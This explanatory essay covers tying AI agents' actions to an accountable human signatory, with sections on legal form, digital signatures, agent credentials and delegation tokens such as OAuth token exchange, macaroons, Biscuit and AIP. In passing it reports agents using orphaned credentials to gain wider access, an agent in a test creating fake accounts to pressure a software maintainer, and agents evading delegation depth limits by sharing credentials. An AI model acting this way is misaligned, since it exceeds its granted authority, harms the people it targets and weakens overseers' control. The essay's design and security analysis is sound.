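# Designing AI agents whose actions trace to an accountable human signatory

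## What a signature commits a person to, and what changes when an agent acts

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools without step-by-step human instruction. Companies now use agents for work that used to end with a professional's signature, such as drafting legal documents, preparing permit applications and changing live software. When one of these actions is wrong, people want to know who answers for it. Researchers and standards bodies are therefore designing systems that tie an agent's actions to a signatory, a natural person whose signature or seal commits them to answer for an act or document. The designs draw on computer security and on much older law about why some acts need a signature.

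In a hypothetical case, Ana Ruiz is a licensed engineer whose client needs a city permit for a retaining wall. She tells an orchestrator, an agent that divides a task among other agents, to prepare the permit package. The orchestrator assigns the work to three sub-agents. One buys soil data within a $500 budget, one runs the calculations, and one files the sealed package through the city's online portal. Ana is the principal, the person on whose behalf the agents act. She is also the signatory, because her seal goes on the drawings. The city's permit office is the relying party, which must decide whether to accept the package the filing agent sent.

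### What a signature does

The United Nations guide to the Model Law on Electronic Commerce, a template statute that countries can adopt, says that a signature on paper identifies a person, makes it certain that this person took part in the act of signing, and associates the person with the content of the document. The signer may be adopting words that somebody else wrote, as Ana does when she signs calculations that an agent produced. The guide notes that some countries accept a stamp or a printed letterhead on a sales contract, while other rules demand a handwritten signature in front of witnesses. It also says that signing an electronic message does not by itself make the message legally valid, because other law determines validity.

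The classic explanation of why law should insist on any such form comes from the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller, who discussed promises in his 1941 article "Consideration and Form". In the extract in Open Casebook's *Formalism in Our Law of Contracts*, Fuller observes that some objections to enforcing a promise have nothing to do with its content. Witnesses may misremember it or lie about it, or the person may have made it on impulse. A ceremony such as a seal meets both objections. Hirsch (2014), in *Formalizing Gratuitous And Contractual Transfers*, summarises the theory: form has an evidentiary function, supplying reliable proof of what somebody agreed to, and a cautionary function, making people think before they commit. Fuller added a "channeling" function: form gives everyone a simple outward test of which promises the law will enforce. As Kennedy (2000) points out in *From the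 Will Theory to the Principle of Private Autonomy*, a person who skips the required form gets no enforceable promise, however plain the intention was.

Ana's seal does all of this. It is proof that she adopted these drawings and no others. Applying it gives her a reason to stop and look again. It also lets the permit clerk tell a final design from a draft without following the mathematics. The Law Commission of England and Wales gives a similar list in its summary of *Electronic execution of documents* and adds the protection of weaker parties.

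Accountability is not on Fuller's list, but it follows from what is. A person who has signed cannot easily say afterwards that somebody else signed, that the document was a different one, or that the act had not seemed important. "Forms must be reserved for relatively important transactions," Fuller wrote, in a line that Hirsch quotes. People who sign four hundred times a day stop taking a signature as a warning that the act matters.

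### Hashes, key pairs and digital signatures

An electronic signature can be as little as a typed name. The UN's trade law commission adopted a Model Law on Electronic Signatures that allows many methods and does not favor any one technology (UNCITRAL, 2001). Most designs for accountable agents depend on digital signatures, which are electronic signatures made with cryptography.

It starts with a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short, fixed-length value called a hash (256 bits in the widely used SHA-256). The same file always gives the same hash, but changing one digit in Ana's calculations gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so the hash can be used to identify the file.

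Signing also requires a key pair, two mathematically related values that a computer generates together. Ana keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. To sign the package, her software hashes it and combines the hash with her private key. To check the signature, the city's portal hashes the file it received and uses her public key to test whether the signature matches that hash.

In RSA, one of the older schemes, the arithmetic works by hand with toy numbers:

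- Ana's public key is the pair 33 and 3. Her private key is 7. Suppose the package hashes to 4.
- Her software raises 4 to the seventh power, which gives 16,384, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16. That is the signature.
- The portal raises 16 to the third power, which gives 4,096, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4. This matches the hash, so the portal accepts the file.
- If somebody alters the package so that it hashes to 5, the signature still yields 4, and the portal rejects the file.

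Anyone can factor 33 into 3 times 11 and use those factors to work out the private key. An ordinary RSA key uses a number of about 617 digits, which nobody has publicly factored.

A valid digital signature proves only that a person or program with access to a particular private key applied it to exactly these bytes. The Law Society of Scotland's *Electronic signatures* guide describes an "advanced" electronic signature as one that is unique to the signatory, can identify them, stays under their sole control and makes any later change detectable. The mathematics makes changes detectable, but a trusted body has to vouch that the key belongs to the named signatory. Whether the key stays under the signatory's sole control depends on where they store it and which programs may use it.

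In Fuller's terms, digital signatures provide excellent evidence but do nothing to encourage caution, because software can apply a key in milliseconds while its owner sleeps. If Ana lets the filing agent use her key, the city receives flawless proof of a decision that she may never have made. The United Nations guide describes an early form of this problem, in which computers generate offers and acceptances without immediate human intervention, raising doubts about whether the parties intended anything at all.

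### Four words that are easy to confuse

Suppose the soil report gives the friction angle, a measure of how well the soil holds itself up, as 28 degrees, but the calculation agent enters 38. The wall comes out too weak, and a year later it leans into a neighbour's garden.

Traceability is the ability to reconstruct which person, agents and grants of authority led to an action. For example, an investigator has traceability if she can establish from the logs that the calculation agent entered 38 at 14:02, on the orchestrator's instruction and under authority that came from Ana.

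The person responsible is whoever was in charge of the matter and could have handled it properly. A colleague who promised Ana he would check the soil figures and never did is responsible for the error, even if his name is in no log and nobody ever asks him about it.

The public administration scholar Mark Bovens defines accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Ana is accountable when a licensing board can question her about the 38 and suspend her licence.

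Legal liability is what a court can make somebody pay or suffer. Ana's firm may have to pay for the garden even though none of its directors had heard of the wall. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) notes that corporate law places liability on the firm as a single entity rather than on its individual employees, and uses this as a precedent for proposing similar structures for groups of agents.

Traceability does not by itself produce accountability, though much technical writing treats it as if it did. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) asks who is accountable when agent A asks agent B to delete a file and B does so. Its answer is a log entry with the calling agent's identity, the task, the authorisation token, the time and the outcome. None of the dozen fields in the sample format names a human being, so an investigator could learn from the log what happened to the file but not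 whom to question.

Official definitions are more ambitious. A design principle from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) requires that security-relevant actions be traceable to the entity on whose behalf they occur. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026) accepts such definitions but objects that the traced record does not establish whether the act was justified, so someone has to judge that. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) states that accountability needs identifiable actors, a way to question them and the possibility of consequences, as well as records.

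Even a perfect trace can lead to a company that has dissolved, or to a junior employee who clicked a button and had no power to refuse. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) argues that for acts with legal consequences, such as fraud or breach of contract, only a reliable path to a definite legal principal has legal force, and that the path needs two separately verifiable links, from the action to the agent and from the agent to the principal. That is a stricter requirement than a log, but the legal principal can still be a company. Although a company can pay damages, the cautionary function of a signature requires a person who can read a drawing and hesitate before signing it.

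### What agents change

Professionals have long signed work that others prepared, and engineers have used calculation software for decades. According to *No One to Blame* (2026), agents differ from passive tools because they pursue open-ended goals over long periods with little human intervention, whereas passive tools carry out defined tasks within set bounds. Medsker and Virmani (2026) argue in *The accountability vacuum* that the usual way of finding fault assumes that the actors are human, that decisions follow one another and that people can identify the causes afterwards; agents undermine all three assumptions at once.

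The speed and volume of agents' actions limit how carefully a person can review them. If Ana's three sub-agents make 400 calls to software tools in twenty minutes, spending one minute on each call would take her six hours and forty minutes and erase the time saved. In the NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) expect that the scale and range of automated actions could grow exponentially. In *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026), practitioners report that deployers already find it difficult to oversee every agent and its decisions, and one practitioner insists on human validation before any agent changes the settings on machinery. The obvious danger is rubber-stamping, in which a person approves actions without the examination that approval is supposed to certify.

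Hand-offs between agents also weaken the link to a person. Ana instructed the orchestrator and never spoke to the filing agent. According to *AI Identity* (2026), after three or four such steps, no system in production can establish who authorised the final action or who is responsible for it. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) leaves open whether responsibility should fall on the agent's owner, the user who triggered it, the organisation that deployed it or the developers who gave it unrestricted access to a computer's command line. Medsker and Virmani are right that a human choice lies behind every permission an agent holds, so "the system acted autonomously" explains nothing. But responsibility is still hard to assign, because there are many such choices and different people made them.

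Logs may not show whether the user or the agent acted, because an agent working under its user's login leaves entries that look like the user's. *SARC* (2026), a proposal for building governance rules into agent systems, argues that an agent acting for a user is not the user and that the record must distinguish the two.

People affected by an agent's harmful behaviour cannot reliably identify even the account behind it. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an authorised party plant chosen signals in content the agent will read, so that the AI vendor can search for them in a narrow time window of its session logs. The method identified sessions reliably in tests on communication, web and cyber agents, even when an adversary transformed the content. However, it traces the agent only to an account, and somebody still has to establish who is behind that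 account.

The law has not filled the gap. Medsker and Virmani note that the EU has withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) argues that the directive's presumption of fault would not have covered harm caused by a combination of agents anyway, since nobody manufactures the combination.

### The design goal

A goal for these systems is that every consequential action by an agent can be traced to a named person who knew of it, could have stopped it and can be sanctioned for it.

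Each condition excludes a case that a weaker design would allow. "Named person" rules out a trail that ends at an agent, an account or a firm. "Knew of it" rules out an owner who was listed in a register but never saw the action. "Could have stopped it" rules out a person who learns of the filing from the log the next morning. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* observes that without the power to intervene, tracing can only reconstruct events after they happen. "Can be sanctioned" rules out a signatory whom no board, court or employer can reach.

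This requires more than current policy statements do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), under "Traceable Identity", calls for establishing which agent did what, on whose behalf and with what authorisation, and for identifiers that help people intervene when a system malfunctions. It does not require anyone to have known of the particular act.

A workable reading of "consequential" covers actions that spend money, change somebody's legal position or are hard to undo. Filing the permit package clearly qualifies. The soil data purchase is a harder case because Ana set the $500 limit but may not know which supplier the agent paid. She gave a standing authorisation, consent given once for a class of future actions, and designs differ on whether that counts as knowing of this purchase.

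To meet the goal, a design needs at least these parts:

- A credential for each agent that a relying party can connect to a verified person. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) asks for a designated human owner for every AI identity, accountable in substance and not merely on paper.
- A delegation chain, meaning an ordered, checkable record of the grants of authority from Ana through the orchestrator to the agent that acts. Each grant may narrow the authority received but never widen it.
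- An approval bound to its object, so that Ana's consent covers the hash of this package and no other, with standing authorisations only inside stated limits.
- A record that nobody can alter unnoticed.
- A working means of stopping the action before it takes effect, including a rule for agents that go on running after the person who authorised them has logged off.
- A duty to examine the work before signing, with enough time and competence to carry it out.
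- A forum that can call the signatory to explain and can impose a penalty.

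## Linking an agent's credentials to a verified person

Before the city can learn who is accountable for the filing agent, someone has to verify Ana's identity and link the agent to her. This takes four steps, which different organisations often carry out.

1. **Identity proofing.** This is the check that a person is who they claim to be. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines*, which it revised in 2025, break it into parts. The checker collects enough details to single out one Ana Ruiz among everyone with that name, confirms that her documents are genuine, and then confirms that they belong to the person presenting them, for instance by comparing her face with the photograph. At the highest of three assurance levels, a trained member of staff must meet her in person and record a biometric, such as a fingerprint. None of this shows that Ana is an engineer. For that, the checker has to consult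 the licensing board's register, and consult it again later, because licences lapse.
2. **Issuing a credential.** Ana needs a way to show later that she is the person who passed the check. In a strong version, a small hardware device generates her key pair and never releases the private key. A certificate authority, an organisation that vouches for keys, signs a file containing her name, her public key and an expiry date. If she loses the device, the authority revokes the certificate.
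3. **Registering the agent.** Ana's firm gives the filing agent an identifier and a key pair of its own, and enters both in a register.
4. **Recording who answers for it.** An administrator can type Ana's name into the register, or Ana can use her own key to sign a statement that she answers for this agent from this date. The signed statement is much better evidence, since anyone can put a colleague's name in a form.

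All the later steps depend on a correct identity check. If an impostor passes it with Ana's stolen passport, every signature that follows will be mathematically valid but will trace to Ana instead of the impostor.

### Why an agent needs its own credentials

The quickest way to set up an agent is to skip the last two steps and give it Ana's password. People commonly do this with both personal and company logins, according to NIST's August 2026 post *Back to the Future*. The city's log then names Ana whether she or the agent filed the package, so she cannot prove that a filing was not hers, and she can blame the agent for one that was. NIST is especially concerned about sectors that need non-repudiation, meaning that a party cannot credibly deny a transaction afterwards. Its examples are financial transactions and the sharing of health information.

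A shared password also makes the agent harder to stop, because changing the password locks Ana out too. If the agent has its own credential, the firm can revoke it without affecting Ana's access.

In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, South (2025) argues that delegation should replace this kind of impersonation. Under delegation, a service needs separate proof that the agent is the software it claims to be and that an identified user meant to give it particular permissions. The agent usually carries those permissions in a signed token, and the service can always tell the agent apart from the user.

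Many agents carry an API key, a long secret string that a service issues to a program. Anyone with a copy can use it, so it doesn't prove who is using it. NIST notes that people often leave such keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. It is safer to tie the token to a key pair, so that the agent must also prove that it holds the private key. A thief who copies only the token cannot do that. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting tokens.

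NIST's remedy for credential sharing is to give each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, bound to the identity of "the user or system operating the agent". Because the operator can be a system, an agent run by a scheduling program can have valid credentials that aren't linked to any person.

### What an agent identifier identifies

The name "filing agent" could refer to a software product, the copy that Ana's firm configured, or the run that filed her package on Tuesday. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that this ambiguity came up at a recent meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes internet standards. Engineers there discussed OAuth, the usual standard for giving one program limited access to another. OAuth identifiers have not always distinguished a piece of software from one running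 instance of it.

In their 2024 paper *IDs for AI Systems*, Alan Chan and colleagues propose an identifier for each running instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, with information attached for whoever has to deal with it. They compare this to aircraft, where an identifier can pick out one Boeing 747 and also lead to facts about other 747s. A relying party could use the identifier to look up safety certifications, an investigator could find out whom to investigate, and someone facing a malfunctioning system could find out whom to call to shut it down. Chan and colleagues think the case for identifiers is strongest where AI systems can have large effects, for example by making financial transactions.

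For accountability, IDs for individual instances are clearly better than IDs for products, because two runs of the same product can have different principals. If Ana and a rival firm use the same calculation software, an investigator can't tell from the product's name whose agent entered 38 degrees.

Companies already have a version of this problem with ordinary software. Engineers use the term "workload" for a running program that communicates with other programs. An IETF group called Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE) is writing standards for identifying workloads across systems that different organisations run. In its design, an issuer gives the workload a short-lived signed token containing the workload's identifier and public key. When the workload makes a request, it proves it holds the matching private key, and the receiving service checks both the token and the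 proof.

A program must still obtain its first token without a stored password. Booth and colleagues are considering SPIFFE, an existing framework for workload identity, as a way for agents to do this. Its companion software, SPIRE, checks facts about the running program from outside, such as which machine and system account it runs under. It issues a credential only if those facts match an entry that an administrator registered beforehand.

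Workload identity therefore gives the city good evidence of which software sent the package and which organisation runs it, but it does not identify a person. Ana's firm must keep the record that connects the workload to her, and the city must trust the firm to keep it properly.

### Sponsors in Microsoft's Entra Agent ID

Microsoft builds such a record into Entra, the service that many organisations use to manage staff accounts. Entra Agent ID gives agents their own accounts. According to KBY Technologies' *Copilot Studio Entra Agent ID*, Microsoft's agent-building tool Copilot Studio now creates an account for every new agent, and customers cannot opt out. Microsoft (2026) reported in November that organisations had registered more than 50 million agents since May in Agent 365, its product for managing them, and that this raised the question of who owned each one.

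Microsoft's rules require every new agent identity to have at least one sponsor, a business representative who answers for the agent's purpose and decides whether to keep it. The sponsor can disable the agent but cannot change its technical settings. Those are managed by an owner, which is optional and may be another piece of software. A user who creates an agent through an application without naming a sponsor automatically becomes its sponsor.

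The sponsor requirement can be met without naming a person, because a group can also be a sponsor. Every member of the group then has a sponsor's rights. One agent can have up to 100 sponsors, including up to five groups. An agent sponsored by three whole departments therefore meets the requirement, but if it files a bad permit, each member can plausibly say they thought someone else was watching it.

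A single sponsor is better, but sponsorship covers the agent's existence and access, and the sponsor may not know about a particular action. Also, not every agent has its own identity. In Microsoft Foundry, another tool for building agents, unpublished agents in the same project share an identity, according to Microsoft's governance overview.

The same overview states that when a sponsor leaves the organisation, sponsorship passes automatically to the sponsor's manager, so that a human is always accountable. But Microsoft's *Configure Lifecycle Workflows for Sponsor Mover/Leaver Scenarios* says that unless the organisation has set up notifications, the transfer happens silently. The agent keeps its permissions, and the manager does not know that they have become responsible for it, which Microsoft calls "orphaned accountability". It is unclear how automatic the transfer is, because Microsoft's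 instructions for administrators list it among the tasks they select when setting up a workflow.

### A person, a company or an "A-corp"

Designers have to decide whose name is at the root of the chain. If they choose Ana, they name someone who can understand the drawings, refuse to file them and lose her licence over them. But a person can also fall ill, move abroad or run out of money. Naming one person can also be partly inaccurate when an agent takes instructions from a whole team. South notes that no popular protocol supports agents that several people share.

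Suppose Ana changes jobs. She should still answer for the permits she sealed at her old firm, but not for anything the firm's agents do after she leaves. This requires dated records and a rule that the agents she signed for stop until a successor signs for them. An automatic transfer is more convenient because the agents keep running, but it removes the successor's chance to review them and refuse.

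If an agent's credentials trace to a company rather than a person, they are not interrupted when employees leave, because the company's name on them stays the same. The company can also carry insurance and pay for damage such as a collapsed wall. But because the name doesn't change, outsiders cannot tell whether anyone at the company is still watching the agents. Individuals can be held accountable under this arrangement only if the company keeps a dated record of who is in charge of each agent and must produce it when a court or licensing board asks.

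In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose a new legal entity, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp, which humans would own and AIs would run. They want it to solve two problems: "thin" identity, or tying each AI action to a human principal, and "thick" identity, or sorting AIs into stable units with coherent goals so the law can reward and punish the AIs themselves.

An A-corp could own property, make contracts and be sued. Each of its acts would have to carry a digital certificate unique to that A-corp, and the law would disregard any act without one. The A-corp could not escape responsibility for a certified act by arguing that a sub-agent had exceeded its instructions. Its owners would have to be identifiable humans. They would disclose their ownership when they formed the A-corp, which many US states do not require of limited liability companies. A change of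 owner would take effect only once it was on the public record, so a departing owner would remain the owner until then.

The proposal is weaker on holding that owner liable. Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability, under which owners normally lose no more than their stake. If an A-corp with $10,000 in assets had designed the retaining wall and the neighbour's repairs cost $80,000, the neighbour would be $70,000 short. Courts could make the owner pay the rest in some cases, such as when the A-corp had too little capital or served to hide a fraud. Owners would also remain liable for wrongful conduct they had directly ordered.

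Arbel and colleagues defend the limit by arguing that punishing an owner who could not practicably have prevented the harm deters nobody. They compare the AI to a Walmart employee who goes on a murderous rampage. The law needs to be able to punish the employee as well as the company, because the employee could most easily have prevented the killing. In an A-corp, the threat of losing money and computing power is supposed to deter the AI. This may be right, but it rests on reasoning about how AIs would respond to incentives, and no A-corp yet exists to test it.

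An A-corp would still need a licensed professional like Ana to get the wall approved, because its owner may be an investor who cannot read a drawing and has no licence for a board to suspend.

### The NIST project

The main US government effort on these questions is at NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example systems from commercial products and publishes guides to them. In a February 2026 concept paper, Booth and colleagues asked for views on a possible project on agents. Their questions included whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last only for a task, how to bind it to a human identity, and how to trace the agent's actions back to a human's authorisation. Comments closed on 2 April.

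*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the notice for a November talk, says the NIST paper drew more than 600 formal responses. One respondent, the identity company SpruceID, suggested that an agent needing extra permissions should send a request to a human approver or to another authorised agent. Approval by another agent could take the person out of the chain altogether. NIST also ran a separate inquiry into agent security, and the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) found a consensus in those filings that NIST's identity guidelines are the right foundation but incomplete for agents.

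The project is still at an early stage. NIST followed its August post with a second in October, Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026). NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, announces a summary of the comments and invites further feedback on a rolling basis. The demonstration is still being planned, according to Galluzzo's notice. Government agencies have the same need. In August, the US intelligence official Doug Cossa said they had no unified system for establishing agents' identity, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

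The project will begin with agents that an enterprise runs on systems it controls, and may cover external agents from untrusted sources later. The planned scope would not cover Ana's case, because her filing agent is external to the city's permit office.

### Privacy and names revealed only in a dispute

Flanagan objects that identifying agents could expose the people who use them. Services already track people across websites, but an agent's requests can reveal much more than a browsing history. Her example is a traveller who asks an agent to find a cheap flight that accommodates a medical condition and gets her to a job interview without her employer finding out. If the airline, the clinic and the recruiter all receive the same identifier, they can combine what each knows about her. Flanagan also points out that a service can often confirm an agent's authority without learning who granted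 it.

One partial remedy is to give each service a different pseudonym for the same person. Group signatures, which the cryptographers David Chaum and Eugène van Heyst introduced in 1991, go further. In a typical scheme, an organisation checks each member's identity, and each member receives a different private key, but one public key verifies all their signatures. The company selling soil data can tell that a verified member authorised the purchase, but not which member, or whether two purchases came from the same one. A designated party, the opener, holds a key that can recover the signer's identity. If the payment proves fraudulent, the seller takes the signature to the opener, who identifies Ana as the signer.

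This keeps a reliable path to the principal, which *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* required. The weakness is that the opener, who holds the special key, can unmask people even when there is no dispute. Splitting the key between two organisations makes abuse harder but also slows legitimate requests.

The appropriate level of privacy depends on the act. The soil data seller needs to be paid and has little use for Ana's name, but the permit office needs her name, which her seal has always displayed.

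### Where the link breaks

Credentials can be stolen, or lent between colleagues. Short-lived credentials limit the damage, since a stolen one may expire within an hour. Ana's own credential is more valuable to a thief than her agent's, because whoever holds it may be able to register new agents in her name. NIST warns that agents themselves, while pursuing a goal, can find orphaned credentials and use them to gain wider access. The log will then point to whoever held those credentials before.

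Other agents never had a link to a person. Anyone with suitable hardware can download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its trained parameters, and run it without registering. Registration does not always create such a link. The Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect AI models to outside tools, relied on a method that let any program register itself and receive credentials. Such credentials can show that the same program has returned, but not whose program it is. South calls this a critical security flaw because it creates large numbers of anonymous clients.

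A relying party can refuse any agent that has no verified person behind it, provided it can recognise an agent. NIST says consumer services may struggle to recognise an agent that uses a human's login. South notes that agents that operate a web browser the way a person does also bypass the controls services place on programs.

Agents can also act through accounts that no scheme covers. In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer of a real software project.

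People who use agents have a reason to leave such gaps open. Arbel and colleagues observe that anyone who risks liability for an AI's actions would prefer those actions to be hard to trace. They propose limited liability as an incentive to register. They also suggest that governments may eventually have to require registration before anyone deploys capable agents, and enforce this by restricting access to, for example, computing power and US markets.

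## Passing authority from a person through a chain of agents

An agent with its own credentials can still pass for Ana if it uses her access token, a short-lived digital pass that her programs receive after she logs in. As with a shared password, the city then cannot tell from its log whether Ana or the agent acted. The token also carries every permission Ana has, so an agent whose only job is to buy soil data could withdraw her other permit applications. Reece (2026) warns in *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* that an attacker who takes over such an agent gains the person's full authority.

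A delegation chain avoids this by giving each agent only part of Ana's authority, in grants that the city can check.

### Recording both the person and the agent

OAuth has had a partial answer since 2020. An extension called Token Exchange, or RFC 8693, lets a program trade one token for another at the authorization server, the service that issues tokens. In the new token, the "sub" (subject) field holds the person the program is working for, and the "act" (actor) field holds the program itself. A simplified token for the filing agent looks like this:

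```
"iss":   "ruiz-engineering"        (who issued the token)
"sub":   "ana.ruiz"
"act":   { "sub": "filing-agent",
           "act": { "sub": "orchestrator" } }
"aud":   "city-permit-portal"      (where it is valid)
"scope": "file-permit"
"exp":   "17:00"
```

The city can now log that the filing agent acted for Ana. The inner "act" field shows that the orchestrator held the authority before the filing agent did. Developers can also use token exchange for impersonation, but then the token has a "sub" and no "act", so the city still can't log which agent acted for Ana.

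The inner field is weak evidence because the standard treats earlier actors as "informational only" (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026, *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chain for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*), and nothing in the token proves the path it took. The server's signature lets the city detect changes to the finished token, but the city has to trust that the server copied the orchestrator's name correctly. Existing specifications also lack a consistent way to represent actors, and McGuinness (2026) proposes one in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*. According to Prakash (2026), in *AIP*, an agent cannot narrow the permissions it passes on, because only the authorization server can do that.

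South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, give the person a larger part. They build on OpenID Connect, the extension of OAuth that handles logins. Ana logs in to her OpenID provider, registers her agent there and issues it a delegation token. The city then receives three linked tokens:

- **The user's ID token.** The provider signs this one, which identifies Ana just as it would in an everyday login.
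- **The agent-ID token.** This identifies the agent and can describe its capabilities, its limitations and its relationship to other AI systems.
- **The delegation token.** Ana signs this herself. It refers to the other two tokens, for instance by their hashes, and contains the agent's permissions and an expiry time. It can also include a summary of the agent's goal and an address for logging what the agent does.

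Ana's own signature provides better accountability than an ordinary OAuth token, which only the server signs. South and colleagues intend the signature to ensure that the user "knowingly granted" the privileges, but it can do so only if Ana understands the permissions she is signing.

Limiting an agent's authority is difficult because people describe jobs, while computers enforce access to resources. South and colleagues distinguish task scoping, which limits what an agent may do ("draft a financial report"), from resource scoping, which limits the files, accounts and tools it may use. They recommend resource scoping as the foundation. Ordinary software can reliably keep a folder read-only, even if somebody tricks the agent.

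To make such rules easier to write, they suggest that Ana describe the limits in plain language, a language model translate them into formal rules, and Ana correct and approve the result. They leave the reliability of the translation to future work. If the model lists the wrong folder and Ana misses the mistake, she will have signed a permission she didn't intend to give.

### Narrowing authority at each step

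The rule that grants may only narrow authority is called attenuation. A scope can be treated as a set of permitted actions. Let S0 be the scope Ana grants and Si the scope that the agent at hop i receives, where a hop is one hand-off. The rule for every hop is

Si ⊆ S(i−1)

which means that everything in Si must also be in S(i−1). It follows that Sn ⊆ S0 for a chain of any length n, so no agent can end up with authority that Ana did not give.

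Spending limits and expiry times follow the same rule. Permission to spend up to $200 is a subset of permission to spend up to $500, and a token that expires at noon is narrower than one that expires at 5 p.m.

Ana's grant might produce these four tokens:

| Field | Orchestrator | Soil data agent | Calculation agent | Filing agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token number | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Granted by | Ana | Orchestrator | Orchestrator | Orchestrator |
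| On behalf of | Ana | Ana | Ana | Ana |
| Permitted actions | Buy soil data; read and write the project folder; file the wall's permit package | Buy soil data | Read and write the project folder | File the wall's permit package |
| Spending limit | $500 | $500 | $0 | $0 |
| Expires | 17:00 | 12:00 | 15:00 | 17:00 |

The orchestrator receives everything Ana grants, so S1 equals S0. Each sub-agent's scope, S2, is a different part of S1. If the soil data agent gives a helper permission to file the package, the check fails because filing is in S0 but not in that agent's S2. A verifier therefore has to compare each grant with the one before it, since comparing only the last grant with Ana's would miss this.

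Attenuation limits the damage a faulty or hijacked agent can do. The calculation agent can ruin the drawings, but it cannot file them or spend money. But the rule does not limit total spending, because the orchestrator could give two agents $500 each without breaking it.

### Macaroons and Biscuits

An agent that creates sub-agents every few seconds needs to narrow the authority it passes on without asking a server each time. Macaroons, a token format that Arnar Birgisson and colleagues introduced in 2014, allow this. They use a function called HMAC, which combines a secret key with a message to produce a short tag from which nobody can recover the key.

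- The issuer, which holds a secret key K, computes tag 0 = HMAC(K, "Ana's grant") and gives it to the orchestrator.
- The orchestrator adds a condition by computing tag 1 = HMAC(tag 0, "only buy soil data").
- It adds another with tag 2 = HMAC(tag 1, "spend at most $500"), and passes the soil data agent the text of the conditions and tag 2.

To remove the spending limit, the soil data agent would need tag 1, which it cannot calculate from tag 2. A service that knows K can recompute the tags and check that they match. The rule Si ⊆ S(i−1) holds automatically, because a holder can only add conditions.

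A service needs K to check a macaroon, and anyone with K can also make one, so every verifier could forge macaroons, as Prakash notes. This may be acceptable inside one company, but if Ana's firm shares K with the city, a valid macaroon no longer proves that the firm issued it.

Biscuit, a newer format, replaces the shared secret with digital signatures. A token consists of blocks, and each block contains the public key for checking the signature on the next. The city needs only the public key for the first block to check the whole chain of signatures. Each block can contain conditions in Datalog, a simple logic language, and the city must reject a request that fails a condition in any block.

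Google DeepMind researchers have proposed Delegation Capability Tokens, which apply macaroons to delegation between agents. Prakash agrees with their emphasis on attenuation but notes that the proposal includes no protocol or implementation.

### The Agent Identity Protocol

Prakash's Agent Identity Protocol (AIP), published in March 2026, adds features that Biscuit lacks, including ways to look up an agent's public key and send tokens through common agent protocols. Prakash cites a security scan of about 2,000 Model Context Protocol servers, none of which had authentication.

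AIP has two formats. When one agent calls one tool, AIP uses a JSON Web Token (JWT), a common format for a small signed set of labelled fields. The fields contain the issuer, the agent, the permitted tools, a spending ceiling, a maximum delegation depth and an expiry time. The "sub" field identifies the agent receiving the authority, whereas in OAuth token exchange it identifies the person, so an investigator who confused the two meanings would blame the wrong party.

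Longer chains use Biscuit. Ana's purchase of soil data would involve three blocks:

1. **Authority.** Ana's system grants the permissions and signs the block. This sets the ceiling for the whole chain.
2. **Delegation.** The orchestrator adds the soil data agent's identity, its narrower permissions and a reason, such as "buy borehole data for the retaining wall". It signs with its own key.
3. **Completion.** After the purchase, the soil data agent can add the hash of the result and the cost. This is the agent's own account, which the orchestrator or an outside reviewer can countersign.

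The overhead is tiny. Prakash measured 0.049 milliseconds to check a JWT in Rust and 0.189 in Python. Each delegation adds 340 to 380 bytes, and checking a chain of five took less than a millisecond. In a test where one agent delegated to another, both using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model, AIP took 2.35 milliseconds out of about 2.75 seconds, or 0.086 percent. These tests ran on a single machine, and the Gemini test had only ten runs, so they are weak evidence of performance across a busy network. Even so, the overhead is clearly not a reason to leave out the cryptography.

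The security tests are less informative. Prakash tried six attacks 100 times each. AIP blocked all 600 attempts, while an ordinary signed JWT blocked 400. The JWT stopped agents from using tools outside their permissions and caught expired tokens, altered tokens, and tokens checked against the wrong key. It missed agents that delegated more times than allowed or left the reason for a delegation blank.

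Because the software applies fixed rules, repeating an attack 100 times shows little more than trying it once. The tests show that the implementation enforces six of its own rules. None of the tests involved an agent misusing permissions it legitimately held, which Prakash's threat model treats as outside the protocol's scope.

The two attacks that only AIP caught are also easy to get around. An agent can give a meaningless reason, since the rule requires only that the field not be empty. An agent that has reached the depth limit can let another agent use its credentials, or make requests on the other agent's behalf. A depth limit therefore doesn't prevent delegation but only hides it, according to the October specification of a rival protocol. This objection seems right to me only where

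 one agent can reach another outside the protocol, but nearly all agents can.

### Human Delegation Provenance

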